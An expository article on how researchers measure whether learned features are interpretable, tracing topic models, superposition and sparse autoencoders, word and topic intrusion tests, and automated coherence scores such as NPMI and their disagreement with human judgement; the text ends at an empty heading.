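# Measuring whether features found in neural networks are interpretable

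## Features, topics and what it means to interpret them

Interpretability research tries to explain how neural networks, such as language and image models, work in terms that a person can follow. A network turns each input into long lists of numbers, and researchers search those numbers for features, which are candidate units of meaning. Ideally, each feature stands for one thing, such as text in French or the mention of a dog. Recent methods produce tens of thousands of candidates from a single layer of a network, without anyone specifying in advance what to look for. But the candidates have no labels, so someone has to decide what each one means, if anything. Researchers would like to base that decision on measurements rather than impressions.

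Statisticians who modelled large collections of text faced the same problem two decades earlier. The topics their models found are easier to picture than neural network features, so they are a good place to start.

### Topic models

A topic model is a statistical model that describes documents as mixtures of topics, where each topic is a probability distribution over words. Blei, Ng and Jordan (2003), in *Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, introduced the best-known one, usually shortened to LDA. It assumes that every document comes about in three steps:

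1. Draw the document's length.
2. Draw its topic proportions θ, a set of shares that sum to one, from a Dirichlet distribution (a standard distribution over such shares).
3. For each word position, pick a topic according to θ, then pick a word from that topic's distribution.

Slides from the *Blei Topic Modeling Workshop 2013* illustrate this with a genetics topic, in which "gene" has probability 0.04 and "dna" 0.02, and a neuroscience topic, in which "brain" has probability 0.04 and "neuron" 0.02. If a document is 70% genetics and 30% neuroscience, and "gene" hardly ever comes from the neuroscience topic, the chance that a given word is "gene" is 0.7 × 0.04 = 0.028. By the same reasoning, the chance of "brain" is 0.012. If β is the table with one row per topic and one column per word, and θ is the document's topic proportions, the expected word frequencies are β<sup>T</sup>θ. People call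 this a "bag-of-words" model because it ignores word order.

To fit the model, a researcher works backwards from existing documents. The researcher chooses the number of topics, and an algorithm searches for topics and proportions that make the observed words probable. A person, not the algorithm, gives a topic a name such as "genetics" after reading its ten or twenty most probable words. In a footnote, Blei and colleagues explain that they say "topics" to draw on intuitions about text, and that they "make no epistemological claims" about these variables beyond their use in representing distributions over words. Anyone who uses a topic model to study an archive needs a stronger claim than that. The usual check measures how much probability the model gives to documents it has not seen. This doesn't support the stronger claim, because a model can predict words well with topics that no reader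 can make sense of.

### Neurons that respond to several things

A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. The output is the neuron's activation. The activations of a layer of *n* neurons form a vector, which is a point in an *n*-dimensional activation space. In a language model, each token (a word or piece of a word) has its own vector at every layer.

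Researchers started by interpreting single neurons, which look like the natural unit. This is difficult because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of one neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) notes that Hinton's connectionist writing raised the possibility of polysemantic neurons in 1981, and credits later work on image networks with popularising it.

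The leading explanation is superposition, which Elhage and colleagues developed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* mutually perpendicular directions. A network that represents more features than that has to let some directions overlap, so reading off one feature also picks up a little of another. If each feature is rare, two overlapping features seldom occur together, and the interference does little harm. A single neuron then responds to several features.

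Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, though. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that if two perpendicular features in a two-neuron layer are rotated 45° from the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features, even though the features don't overlap and no information is lost. Redundancy from noise in training is another possible cause. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a real network. Whatever the cause, it makes sense to search for features among directions in activation space, since the neurons are just the axes set by the architecture.

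### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to find such directions. It takes an activation vector **x** from the network under study, converts it into a much longer list **z** that is mostly zeros, and rebuilds **x** from that list:

$$\mathbf{z} = \sigma(W_{enc}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{enc})$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{dec}\,\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{dec}$$

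The first line is the encoder, where σ is a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The second is the decoder. Each entry of **z** is a latent, and each latent owns one column of the decoder matrix, its direction in activation space. The collection of columns is the dictionary. Training adjusts all the weights to make this loss small:

$$L = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \|\mathbf{z}\|_1$$

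The squared term measures the reconstruction error. The other term penalizes the sum of the latent activations, so a larger λ pushes more of them to zero. Some designs drop the penalty and enforce sparsity directly. A TopK SAE, for example, keeps the *k* largest activations and sets the rest to zero.

Shi and colleagues discuss an arrangement of three directions in a plane at 120° to each other: **d**₁ = (1, 0), **d**₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and **d**₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, with no biases, and λ = 0.1. If the input contains only the first feature at strength 2, then **x** = (2, 0). Its products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1, and ReLU sets the negatives to zero, so the code is (2, 0, 0). The reconstruction is exact, so the loss is just the penalty, 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. Three features can therefore fit into two dimensions as long as only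 one is active at a time.

Adding the second feature at strength 1 changes the input to (1.5, 0.87). The products are then 1.5, 0 and −1.5, and the code is (1.5, 0, 0). The second latent stays at zero although its feature is present, and the loss is 0.75 + 0.15 = 0.90. The correct code, (2, 1, 0), would have a loss of only 0.30, but this encoder cannot produce it from this input. If all three features occur at equal strength, they cancel to (0, 0), and no decoder can distinguish the result from an input with no features.

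### The missing answer key

In that example, the right answer was known because the example was built around it. A trained network comes with no list of its features, since its designers never wrote one. The researcher is trying to find out what those features are.

A low loss does not show that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has found the true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four SAE designs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with some features common and most rare. All four designs accounted for about 71% of the variance in the data, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and the best recovered 43%.

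There is also probably no single correct list. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether SAEs find a set of units that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. Their example is a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six latents, one per colour and one per shape, and represent a blue square with two of them. A larger SAE might learn nine, one for every combination, and represent the same square with one. The sparsity penalty favours the nine because, if "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length one, the activations for a blue square sum to 2 with six latents but only about 1.41 with nine. Both sets of latents reconstruct the data perfectly, and a reader would find both easy to understand.

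Real SAEs behave similarly. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first and found that a latent for Einstein split into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They also added latents from large SAEs to small ones. Some of these latents improved the reconstruction, so the small SAEs had been missing some information entirely.

The features an SAE learns depend partly on its random seed. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B and differing only in their seed, shared just 30% of their features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found more consistency among 96 smaller SAEs trained on GPT-2, where a feature reappeared on average in about 75%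 of the other runs. Many features recurred in nearly every run, and a smaller group recurred in almost none. Yet the directions in that unstable group, taken together, covered much the same region of activation space each time. As in the blue square example, this looks more like several dictionaries dividing up one region differently than like noise.

### How far the comparison with topic models goes

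An SAE and a topic model both describe each item as a mixture of parts from a set shared by all items. Both learn the parts without labels and leave a reader to name them. Girrbach and Akata (2026) formalized this resemblance with a derivation in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*.

The starting point is a version of LDA in which a document is an embedding, a single vector that summarises the whole text, instead of a bag of words. As before, the document has topic proportions θ, and the model draws a topic for each of many contributions. LDA would then draw a word from that topic, but the new model draws a direction near the topic's mean direction and a positive strength, and adds their product to a running total. The embedding **D** is the total plus Gaussian noise. On average it is proportional to *W*θ, where the columns of *W* are the topic directions. This has the same form as LDA's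 β<sup>T</sup>θ.

Three assumptions simplify the model. Each document receives a very large number of very small contributions, all contributions from one topic point the same way, and the total strengths of different topics are independent. The embedding then reduces to **D** = *W***a** + noise, where **a** = *s*θ lists the topic proportions scaled by an overall strength *s*. The remaining task is to find the most probable **a** for a given **D**. Gaussian noise turns into a squared error. An exponential prior on *s* turns into a penalty proportional to *s*, and since the entries of **a** are nonnegative and sum to *s*, that penalty is the sum of the entries. With a uniform prior on θ, the quantity to minimise is

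$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\|\mathbf{D} - W\mathbf{a}\|^2 + \lambda\|\mathbf{a}\|_1, \qquad \mathbf{a} \ge 0$$

where σ² is now the variance of the noise. Up to scaling, this is the SAE loss, with the decoder as the topic directions and the latents as topic weights. A similar argument with a hard limit on the number of active topics covers TopK SAEs.

The derivation is less rigorous at the end than at the beginning, because replacing a document's realised topic weights with θ requires a certain parameter to be large, while the final formula sets that parameter to 1. The derivation also doesn't cover the encoder, which guesses **a** in one pass and can miss the best code, as the hand-worked example showed. Still, the shared form is a good reason to expect that problems in measuring topics will also arise in measuring latents.

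Girrbach and Akata model whole documents, while the SAEs used to study language models usually work on the activations at single tokens, a difference that matters for measurement. A latent may fire on "bank" in one sentence and not in the next. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, found that many latents activate on more than one token of a passage, sometimes on several in a row. They therefore showed their judges 32-token passages with the activating tokens highlighted.

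A topic is a distribution over words, so one can print all of it, and the top twenty words are a fair summary. A latent is a rule that assigns a number to every possible token in every possible context. It has no word list, and a judge sees only a sample of its behaviour that somebody chose. Girrbach and Akata had to fit a word distribution to each latent and merge thousands of latents into a few hundred topics or fewer before they could apply topic-model tests such as word intrusion, in which a judge looks for the word that does not belong.

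### Four things "interpretable" can mean

Calling a feature interpretable can amount to any of four claims:

- Recognition: people who look at several activating examples see what they have in common, and can tell further activating examples from other text. Paulo and Belrose adopt this meaning in their paper on evaluation without explanations.
- Description: someone can put the pattern into a short phrase or sentence, which the field calls an explanation.
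- Prediction: a reader who has only the explanation can say which new inputs will activate the feature. Automated interpretability scores test this with a language model as the reader.
- Use: the network's later computation depends on the feature, so that changing it changes the output in the way its supposed meaning suggests.

A latent can meet some of these criteria and fail others. Suppose a latent fires only on the word "shall" in contracts. A reader sees ten examples, notices that they all come from contracts, and writes "legal language". The reader has recognized and described the pattern reasonably well, but the explanation wrongly predicts activations throughout court judgments and statutes, where the latent is at zero. Another latent might follow a cadence of prose that readers recognize at once but cannot describe. A test that begins with a written explanation would mark this latent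 as meaningless.

Use is the most separate of the four. Shi and colleagues note that a network need not use a feature that people can describe well. They grade evidence about features on a scale of six levels. The lowest level is the claim that the activations carry some information about the feature. The next three are reading its value accurately, recovering its direction, and swapping in the reconstruction without changing the model's behaviour. The top two are changing behaviour by intervening on the feature, and predicting the results of interventions that were not used to build the account. None of the levels involves a human reader, so a direction could reach the highest level without making sense to anyone, and a latent that every reader understands could be at the lowest.

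### Validity and reliability

Psychologists and other social scientists, who have long had to measure things they cannot see directly, judge a measurement by its reliability and validity. Reliability is the degree to which repeating the measurement gives the same score. Validity is the degree to which the score measures what it is meant to measure. For example, a score that counted the letters in a feature's explanation would be perfectly reliable but would not be a valid measure of interpretability.

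Validity comes in degrees and has several parts. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which applies this theory to language models that act as judges, takes its list of these parts from Jacobs and Wallach. Among other things, a valid score should cover all relevant aspects of the thing it measures, agree with other measurements of the same thing, and predict outcomes that ought to depend on it. *What Do Learned Models Measure?* (2026) adds a stricter point from the older literature on scientific measurement. When acceptable procedures disagree systematically, this is a sign that the measurement has failed and should not be dismissed as noise. So if two interpretability scores rank the same latents in different orders, it is wrong to average them, because they may well be measuring different claims from the list above.

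A feature's score can be reliable even if the feature itself is unstable. Every judge might give a latent the same high score every time, but the next SAE trained on the same data might not contain that latent.

Whether a score is valid also depends on the claim it is meant to support. Paulo and Belrose treat human judgement as the gold standard, and accept a language model as a judge only to the extent that it agrees with people. That is a reasonable standard for recognition, which is a claim about people. But human agreement cannot show whether the network uses a feature, because people can agree on what a latent means without anyone having changed it and looked at the output.

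## Word intrusion tests for topics

Before 2009, researchers mostly compared topic models by held-out likelihood, which measures how well a model predicts unseen documents. Some instead measured how well the topics worked in another task, such as document search. Neither method evaluates the topics themselves. Papers usually printed a few good-looking topics as evidence that they were meaningful. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) introduced two tests to replace this practice. In word intrusion, people look for a word that doesn't belong to a topic, and in topic intrusion, they look for a topic that doesn't belong to a document.

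### Building a word intrusion question

Each question takes three steps:

1. Pick a topic at random from the fitted model and take its five most probable words.
2. Add an intruder, a word that has low probability in this topic but high probability in some other topic of the same model.
3. Shuffle the six words and ask a person which one does not belong.

Most people shown "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow" pick "apple" immediately. People shown "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire" have no reason to prefer any word, so they guess and are right one time in six on average.

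The low-probability condition excludes words that would fit the topic, such as "sheep" in the animal list. The high-probability condition requires the intruder to be prominent in another topic, which makes it less likely to stand out as a rare word. Most words in a large vocabulary are rare, so an intruder drawn from the whole vocabulary would often be something like "isthmus" among five everyday words. People could find it without seeing any connection between the other five, and an incoherent topic would get a good score. Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, also matched the intruder's frequency in the corpus to that of the topic's top words.

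Chang and colleagues also removed proper nouns before fitting their models, because early trials had required too much encyclopedic knowledge. They told subjects to focus on the meanings of words and ignore grammar and spelling.

### Model precision

The score for a topic is the fraction of subjects who find the intruder. For topic *k* of model *m*,

$$MP_k^m = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \mathbf{1}\left(i_{k,s}^m = \omega_k^m\right)$$

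where ω is the inserted word, *i* is the word that subject *s* chose, *S* is the number of subjects, and **1**(·) equals 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise. If seven of eight subjects choose "apple", model precision is 7/8 = 0.875.

A low score does not always mean that people found the topic meaningless. One topic from the *New York Times* had "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis" among its top words. Seven of the eight subjects chose "taxis" as the intruder, so at most one subject found the real intruder. Model precision was therefore at most 0.125, below the average of 0.167 expected from guessing. Yet these subjects weren't guessing, and apparently saw a politics topic with one word that didn't belong.

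With eight subjects, the score for a single topic is also noisy. If all eight guess independently, there is about a 13% chance that three or more will pick the intruder, giving a meaningless topic a score of at least 0.375. Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, calculated that a reliable comparison between models needs at least fifteen people per topic.

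### Topic intrusion and the topic log odds

The second test checks whether the model has assigned sensible topics to a document. A subject sees the document's title and first few sentences, along with four topics, each shown as its eight most probable words. Three are the document's most probable topics according to the model. The fourth is an intruder, drawn at random from the topics with low probability in that document.

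Wrong answers vary in how badly they conflict with the model, so the score uses the estimated topic proportions θ̂. For document *d*,

$$TLO_d^m = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\left(\log \hat\theta^m_{d,j_*} - \log \hat\theta^m_{d,j_s}\right)$$

where *j*<sub>∗</sub> is the true intruder and *j*<sub>s</sub> is the topic that subject *s* chose. This is the topic log odds. A correct choice contributes zero, which is also the best possible score.

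Suppose the true intruder has a proportion of 0.01 and six of eight subjects find it. The other two choose a topic with a proportion of 0.30, and each contributes log(0.01/0.30) ≈ −3.40. The topic log odds are then 2 × (−3.40) / 8 ≈ −0.85. If those two had chosen a topic with a proportion of 0.05, the log odds would be about −0.40.

The score also depends on how sharply the model divides up its documents. If the intruder's proportion were 0.001 instead of 0.01, the same choices would give a score of −1.43 instead of −0.85. Two models can therefore differ on this measure even when people find the intruder equally often.

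### Likelihood and human judgement pull apart

Chang and colleagues compared three kinds of topic model: LDA; probabilistic latent semantic indexing (pLSI), an older method that fits each document's topic proportions separately; and the correlated topic model (CTM), which can learn that certain topics tend to appear together. They fitted each with 50, 100 and 150 topics to 8,447 *New York Times* articles and to 10,000 Wikipedia articles, holding back a fifth of the documents to compute likelihood. Eight workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, answered each batch of ten questions, and each worker earned 7 to 15 cents a batch.

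CTM was generally the best at predicting unseen documents. On Wikipedia with 150 topics, for example, its average log likelihood per word was −7.39, against −7.43 for LDA, which makes each word about 4% more probable. But people identified the intruding word least often in CTM's topics. LDA had the highest model precision in most cases, and pLSI's precision fell as the number of topics grew. Within each kind of model, versions with better likelihood generally had lower model precision.

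Topic intrusion gave a similar ranking, with LDA and pLSI generally ahead of CTM. Documents on narrow subjects scored well. The Wikipedia article "Lindy Hop", about a dance, had high topic log odds, while "Book", which covers history, science and commerce, was near the bottom.

This is good evidence that likelihood is no substitute for measuring interpretability, but weaker evidence that improving likelihood makes topics worse, because each line is based on only three fits, with 50, 100 and 150 topics. The test may also have been harder on CTM. As Chang and colleagues point out, when a model has correlated topics, the intruder may come from a topic closely related to the one under test. A word from a film topic would be hard to spot in a theatre topic, however well the theatre words fit together. A topic's model precision thus depends partly on the other topics in its model. It also depends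 on vocabulary, since scores were somewhat lower for words with many dictionary senses (a rank correlation of −0.235).

### Rating topics directly

In the other standard human test, people rate how good a topic is, usually on a three-point scale. Newman, Lau and colleagues (2010), in *Automatic Evaluation of Topic Coherence*, had nine people rate 237 topics learned from news articles and books. The raters saw each topic's ten most probable words and scored it from 1 ("useless") to 3 ("useful"). They were told to consider whether the topic was coherent, resembled a subject heading and was easy to label, and whether they could imagine using it to search for documents. All nine gave a 3 to a topic beginning "space earth moon science scientist" and a 1 to one beginning "king bond berry bill ray".

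Raters agreed fairly well. The rank correlation between one rater's scores and the other raters' average score was 0.73 for news and 0.78 for books. Newman and colleagues add that the useless topics were stable statistical features of the data rather than accidents of fitting. A pattern can evidently recur in the data and still mean nothing to a reader.

Rating a topic is closer to what the previous section called description, because raters think about whether they could label the topic. Word intrusion tests recognition, and participants never have to give a label. Each word intrusion question also has a correct answer, while a rating depends on how generous the rater is.

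### What the two tests miss

Expert raters can also say what is wrong with a topic. In *Optimizing Semantic Coherence in Topic Models* (Mimno, Wallach and colleagues, 2011), two specialists in neurological disorders judged 148 topics from medical grant and paper abstracts. They saw each topic's thirty most probable words, together with related grants and papers. They rated 90 topics good, 21 intermediate and 37 bad, and in no case did one rate a topic good and the other rate it bad. The most common problem was "chaining", in which every word connects to some other word but the words do not make sense as a whole. For example, "fatty" and "nucleic" both connect to "acids", but fatty acids and nucleic acids have little else in common.

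Chained topics can pass a word intrusion test. When ten other specialists were tested on the same topics, eight correctly picked "virus" as the intruder in a list that mixed words about cannabinoids with "cxcr4" and "sdf1", which connect to them only through "receptor". That accuracy of 0.8 is about what Hoyle and colleagues report for an LDA model in the original study. Subjects only have to find the least connected word, and every other word on this list was related to at least one other. The question may also have been easier than those in the original study, because Mimno and colleagues drew intruders at random from the corpus and did not require them to be prominent in another topic.

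The opposite error happens when a topic makes sense only to someone who knows the documents. In a 2021 repeat of both tests with online workers, Hoyle and colleagues included a *New York Times* topic with the words "bedroom", "bath", "taxes", "listed" and "broker". A regular reader of the newspaper would recognize its property listings, but only 23% of workers found the intruder, not much better than the 17% expected from guessing. A topic of language from paid death notices also scored 23%, although raters gave it 2.6 out of 3. For a topic of stock-market abbreviations such as "otc", "qtr" and "nyse", 77% found the intruder, but the average rating was only 1.6. People can tell that a word isn't a financial abbreviation without knowing what the abbreviations mean. These disagreements suggest that the two tests measure partly different things, so neither can replace the other.

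Asking workers whether they know the words, as Hoyle and colleagues did, helps with the abbreviations but not with the property listings, where every word is familiar. Unlike the workers, someone studying an archive would have the documents. This difference is part of a broader complaint in Doogan and Buntine's *Topic Model or Topic Twaddle?* that the human tests behind standard evaluations don't resemble how people use topic models in practice.

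A topic can also be coherent but of little use. One of the medical topics consisted of words like "students", "program", "summer" and "training". The specialists rated it good, and it clearly concerns training grants, but it would not help someone trying to learn what neurologists study. Word intrusion cannot detect this problem, and ratings can do so only if raters are instructed to judge usefulness for a particular purpose.

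Finally, both tests evaluate one topic at a time, so two nearly identical topics can both score highly. Prouteau and colleagues designed topic word mixing to detect such duplicates. Participants see eight words and decide whether they come from one topic or two. Half the questions use the top eight words of one topic, and the other half combine the top four words from each of two very similar topics. In the mixed questions, bold type marks the words from one topic, so participants don't have to sort them. If people cannot tell mixed lists from single ones, the model has probably split one theme into two topics.

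### From topics to word vectors

Word vectors, also called word embeddings, represent each word as a list of numbers, often 300, so that words with similar meanings get similar lists. Each position in the list is called a dimension. Sorting the vocabulary by the values in one dimension produces a ranked word list like a topic's, so the word intrusion test can be applied to dimensions almost unchanged. Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell used it in 2012 to test sparse vectors, in which most of the numbers are zero.

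*Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2015) converted four existing sets of dense word vectors into longer vectors that were more than 90% zeros. Each question combined a dimension's top four words with an intruder from the bottom half of that dimension's ranking and the top 10% of another's. Three judges tried to identify the intruder in 100 questions about the dense vectors and 100 about the sparse ones. Their average accuracy was 57% on the dense vectors and 71% on the sparse ones, compared with 20% for guessing. The questions covered only the 25 dimensions in each set whose values varied most across the vocabulary, so these figures don't describe a typical dimension.

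In *SPINE*, Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017) used a sparse autoencoder to turn 300-dimensional GloVe and word2vec vectors into sparse 1,000-dimensional ones. This was years before sparse autoencoders became a common tool for studying language models. Their loss function kept each dimension's average activation low and pushed individual activations towards either 0 or 1. For the word intrusion test, they randomly sampled 300 dimensions for each kind of sparse vector, asked three Mechanical Turk workers each question, and took the majority answer, choosing at random if all three differed. They also ran the test on the original vectors.

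| Vectors | Intruder found (GloVe) | All three workers agree (GloVe) | Intruder found (word2vec) | All three workers agree (word2vec) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original dense vectors | 23% | 22% | 26% | 18% |
| Sparse coding, the 2015 method | 28% | 21% | 42% | 28% |
| SPINE | 68% | 47% | 75% | 48% |

SPINE's lead is large, but the 2015 method scored 71% in its developers' own test and only 28% and 42% here. Random sampling of dimensions probably explains some of the drop. Subramanian and colleagues also limited the older method to 1,000 dimensions, whereas Faruqui and colleagues had used 3,000 for GloVe. Majority voting should have raised the score. If three workers are each right 71% of the time, and their errors are independent and evenly spread, the majority answer is right about 84% of the time. Neither experiment varied these choices one at a time, so the size of each effect is unknown.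 The comparison may also favour SPINE because its developers tuned it with an automated score designed to predict human judgements of coherence, but ran the older method with its recommended settings. Intrusion scores from different papers are comparable only if the sampling and scoring rules match.

On the original GloVe vectors, the workers found the intruder about as often as they would by guessing, yet all three chose the same word on 22% of questions. Three people guessing independently among five words would all agree only 4% of the time. The workers must often have agreed on a wrong word, as with "taxis", so high agreement between judges doesn't show that a dimension is coherent.

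A score near chance also doesn't show that the vectors lack meaning. Subramanian and colleagues stress that words with similar meanings do lie close together in the original spaces. The meaning doesn't line up with individual dimensions, as when rotated features spread across several neurons. They also point out that vectors with one dimension per vocabulary word would be highly interpretable in theory. Such vectors would fail word intrusion completely, because only one word would have a nonzero value on each dimension and the other three "top" words would be arbitrary.

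Later work on word vectors used the same test with some changes. In *Word Equations* (2020), some subjects also saw a label for the dimension, such as "ant", as a hint. Accuracy was significantly higher with the hint (p = 0.040), but a question with a hint tests the label as well as the words. *From communities to interpretable network and word embedding* (2024) calls word intrusion the *de facto* test of interpretability for such dimensions. In its comparison, which sampled 200 dimensions in total, SPINE and a newer method with 4,708 dimensions scored about the same.

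## Automated coherence scores and their disagreement with people

Word intrusion and topic rating need a new group of people for every new set of topics. A researcher tuning a model may fit hundreds of versions and cannot hire raters for each one. Newman and colleagues therefore looked for a formula that could replace the raters. They were inspired by machine translation and document summarisation, where automated scores that correlated well with human judgement had already made large-scale evaluation possible.

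A coherence score is a formula that automatically estimates how well a topic's top words belong together. Most coherence scores rely on the fact that related words tend to occur near each other in ordinary text.

### Normalized pointwise mutual information

The standard score is normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI). To compute it, a program slides a window, usually ten words wide, across a large body of text called the reference corpus. *P*(*a*) is the share of windows that contain word *a*, and *P*(*a*, *b*) is the share that contain both *a* and *b*. For one pair of words,

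$$\mathrm{NPMI}(a,b) = \frac{\log \dfrac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}}{-\log P(a,b)}$$

The numerator is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words occur together to how often they would if they were unrelated. The denominator scales the result to between −1 and 1. Unrelated words score 0, words that only occur together score 1, and words that never occur together score −1. A topic's score is the average over all pairs of its top words (45 pairs for ten words).

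Suppose two common words have probabilities of 0.01 and 0.02 and appear together in 0.002 of the windows. By chance they would appear together in 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002 of them, so they occur together ten times as often as expected. Their NPMI is log 10 divided by −log 0.002, or 2.30 / 6.21 ≈ 0.37. If two rare words have probabilities of 0.0001 each and appear together in 0.00008 of the windows, they occur together 8,000 times as often as expected, and their NPMI is 8.99 / 9.43 ≈ 0.95.

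The second pair is rarer, but when one of its words appears, the other is also more likely to appear. The next table separates these two effects. "Together 80% of the time" means that 80% of the windows containing one word also contain the other.

| | Common words (0.01 each) | Rare words (0.0001 each) |
|---|---|---|
| Together 80% of the time | PMI 4.38, NPMI 0.91 | PMI 8.99, NPMI 0.95 |
| Together 20% of the time | PMI 3.00, NPMI 0.48 | PMI 7.60, NPMI 0.70 |

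PMI tends to be much higher for rare words. *Machine Reading Tea Leaves* (Lau, Newman and Baldwin, 2014) switched to NPMI to reduce this bias. Its raters gave full marks to both "cell hormone insulin muscle receptor" and "album band music release song", although the words in the second topic are far more common. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two topics scored 0.61 and 0.37 with PMI, and 0.59 and 0.56 with NPMI.

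The bottom row of the table shows that some of the bias remains. Rare words also have an advantage that no rescaling can remove. "Music" appears in many passages that don't mention an album, but "basidia", the spore-bearing cells of certain fungi, rarely appears outside texts about fungi. Because specialised words are more likely to occur together, specialised topics tend to get the highest scores.

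Two other common scores are UMass coherence and C<sub>v</sub>. Mimno and colleagues proposed UMass coherence in 2011. It uses the log of the probability that a document containing one top word also contains another. The counts come from the documents that the topic model was fitted to, so it needs no outside corpus. C<sub>v</sub>, from 2015, uses a wider window of about 110 words. Prouteau and colleagues describe the calculation as listing each top word's NPMI with all the top words, adding up these lists, and measuring how similar each word's list is to the total. Two words can therefore score well because they occur with the same other words, even if they seldom occur with each other.

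### Early evidence for the scores

Newman and colleagues tested fifteen formulas against their raters' scores. Plain PMI, with counts from more than two million Wikipedia articles, was the most consistent. Its rank correlation with the average rating was 0.77 for both the news topics and the book topics, which is about how well a single rater agreed with the others.

Another score was computed by searching Google for a topic's ten words and counting how often they appeared in the titles of the first hundred results. It did even better than PMI on news (0.80) but much worse on books (0.51). Newman and colleagues suspect that the web covers the books' subjects less well.

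Lau and colleagues reused the topics from the 2009 word intrusion experiment and collected about eight ratings for each. They compared NPMI with human judgments both topic by topic and averaged over each model's topics. The correlations below use a reference corpus from the same source as the topics.

| | Wikipedia | News |
|---|---|---|
| NPMI and ratings, model averages | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| NPMI and word intrusion, model averages | 0.93 | 0.87 |
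| NPMI and ratings, single topics | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| NPMI and word intrusion, single topics | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| One rater and the other raters, single topics | 0.62 | 0.63 |

For single topics, NPMI matched the average human rating at least as well as an individual rater did. It matched word intrusion results less well. No formula could match both human tests perfectly, because the tests correlated at only about 0.65.

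The model averages look much better because errors on individual topics partly cancel out. But each of those correlations rests on just nine models, so a correlation of 0.90 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.59 to 0.98. The nine models also came from only three methods (LDA, pLSI and CTM), all from 2005 or earlier. This was reasonable evidence that NPMI could rank models of that kind, but researchers later used it for different kinds of models.

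### The validation gap

Neural topic models use a neural network to fit the topics, and many of them start from word vectors learned from large amounts of text. In 2021 Hoyle and colleagues examined forty papers that introduced such models, all of which claimed more coherent topics than earlier models. None reported a systematic human evaluation. Most used NPMI, and many left out details that determine its value. Only ten explicitly named their reference corpus. Several counted co-occurrence across whole documents, a version of NPMI that nobody had compared with human judgement. Six papers cited the software from the 2014 validation, but the citation didn't establish which reference corpus they had used, because the original article recommends a large corpus from the same source as the topics and the software uses Wikipedia by default.

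Only five of the papers tuned every model they compared, so some of the reported gains over older models may have come from leaving those models untuned.

Hoyle and colleagues call the missing human evidence a validation gap, because researchers had validated the metrics on classical topic models but were relying on them for neural ones. They were also concerned about topic models that start from word vectors, since earlier work had shown that common ways of learning these vectors amount to compressing a table of PMI values. Such a model already has much of the information that NPMI tests for, and it can group words that often co-occur in general, whether or not they describe the documents. Some neural models also had NPMI values well above any in the 2014 study, so nobody knew whether the relationship with human judgement held at those values.

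### People judge the neural topics

Hoyle and colleagues compared LDA with two neural models: the Dirichlet-VAE (D-VAE), which had some of the best coherence scores at the time, and the Embedded Topic Model (ETM), which builds its topics from word vectors. They fitted all three to about 28,500 Wikipedia articles and 273,000 *New York Times* articles, preparing the text the same way each time. For each kind of model, they tried 164 random settings, discarded versions with very repetitive topics, and kept the version with the highest NPMI. This gave 50 topics per model and corpus, or 300 in all. At least fifteen online workers rated each topic, and at least fifteen answered its word intrusion question.

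D-VAE had clearly the highest NPMI scores, and LDA was a clear second. On Wikipedia, D-VAE's topics averaged 0.256 over their top five words, compared with 0.156 for LDA. People saw much smaller differences. Average ratings were between 2.5 and 2.8 out of 3 for every model and corpus, and workers found the intruder in 70–80% of questions. D-VAE did better on word intrusion, but LDA received higher ratings.

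Across individual topics, NPMI's rank correlation with human judgments was between 0.17 and 0.43 for word intrusion and between 0.28 and 0.48 for ratings, depending on the reference corpus. C<sub>v</sub> did about as well, and UMass did poorly. Annotators agreed with each other far more closely, at 0.75. Counts from Wikipedia generally gave the best results, even for topics from the *New York Times*. Lau and colleagues, however, had found that counts from the same source as the topics worked best.

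All of these correlations are statistically significant, but that doesn't make a metric good enough for choosing between models. To test this use, Hoyle and colleagues drew two random sets of 50 topics from the 150 for a corpus, treated them as the output of two models, and checked whether the metric and the human scores each showed a significant difference. They repeated this 1,000 times. Of the significant differences in NPMI, 31–48% did not appear in the human scores. The lowest rate for any metric was 19%, from C<sub>v</sub>.

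NPMI also missed real differences. In 71–78% of the cases where it showed no difference between two sets of Wikipedia topics, the human scores differed. This is partly because the human comparison had more statistical power, with at least fifteen judgements per topic, while NPMI gave only one number.

### Unfamiliar words

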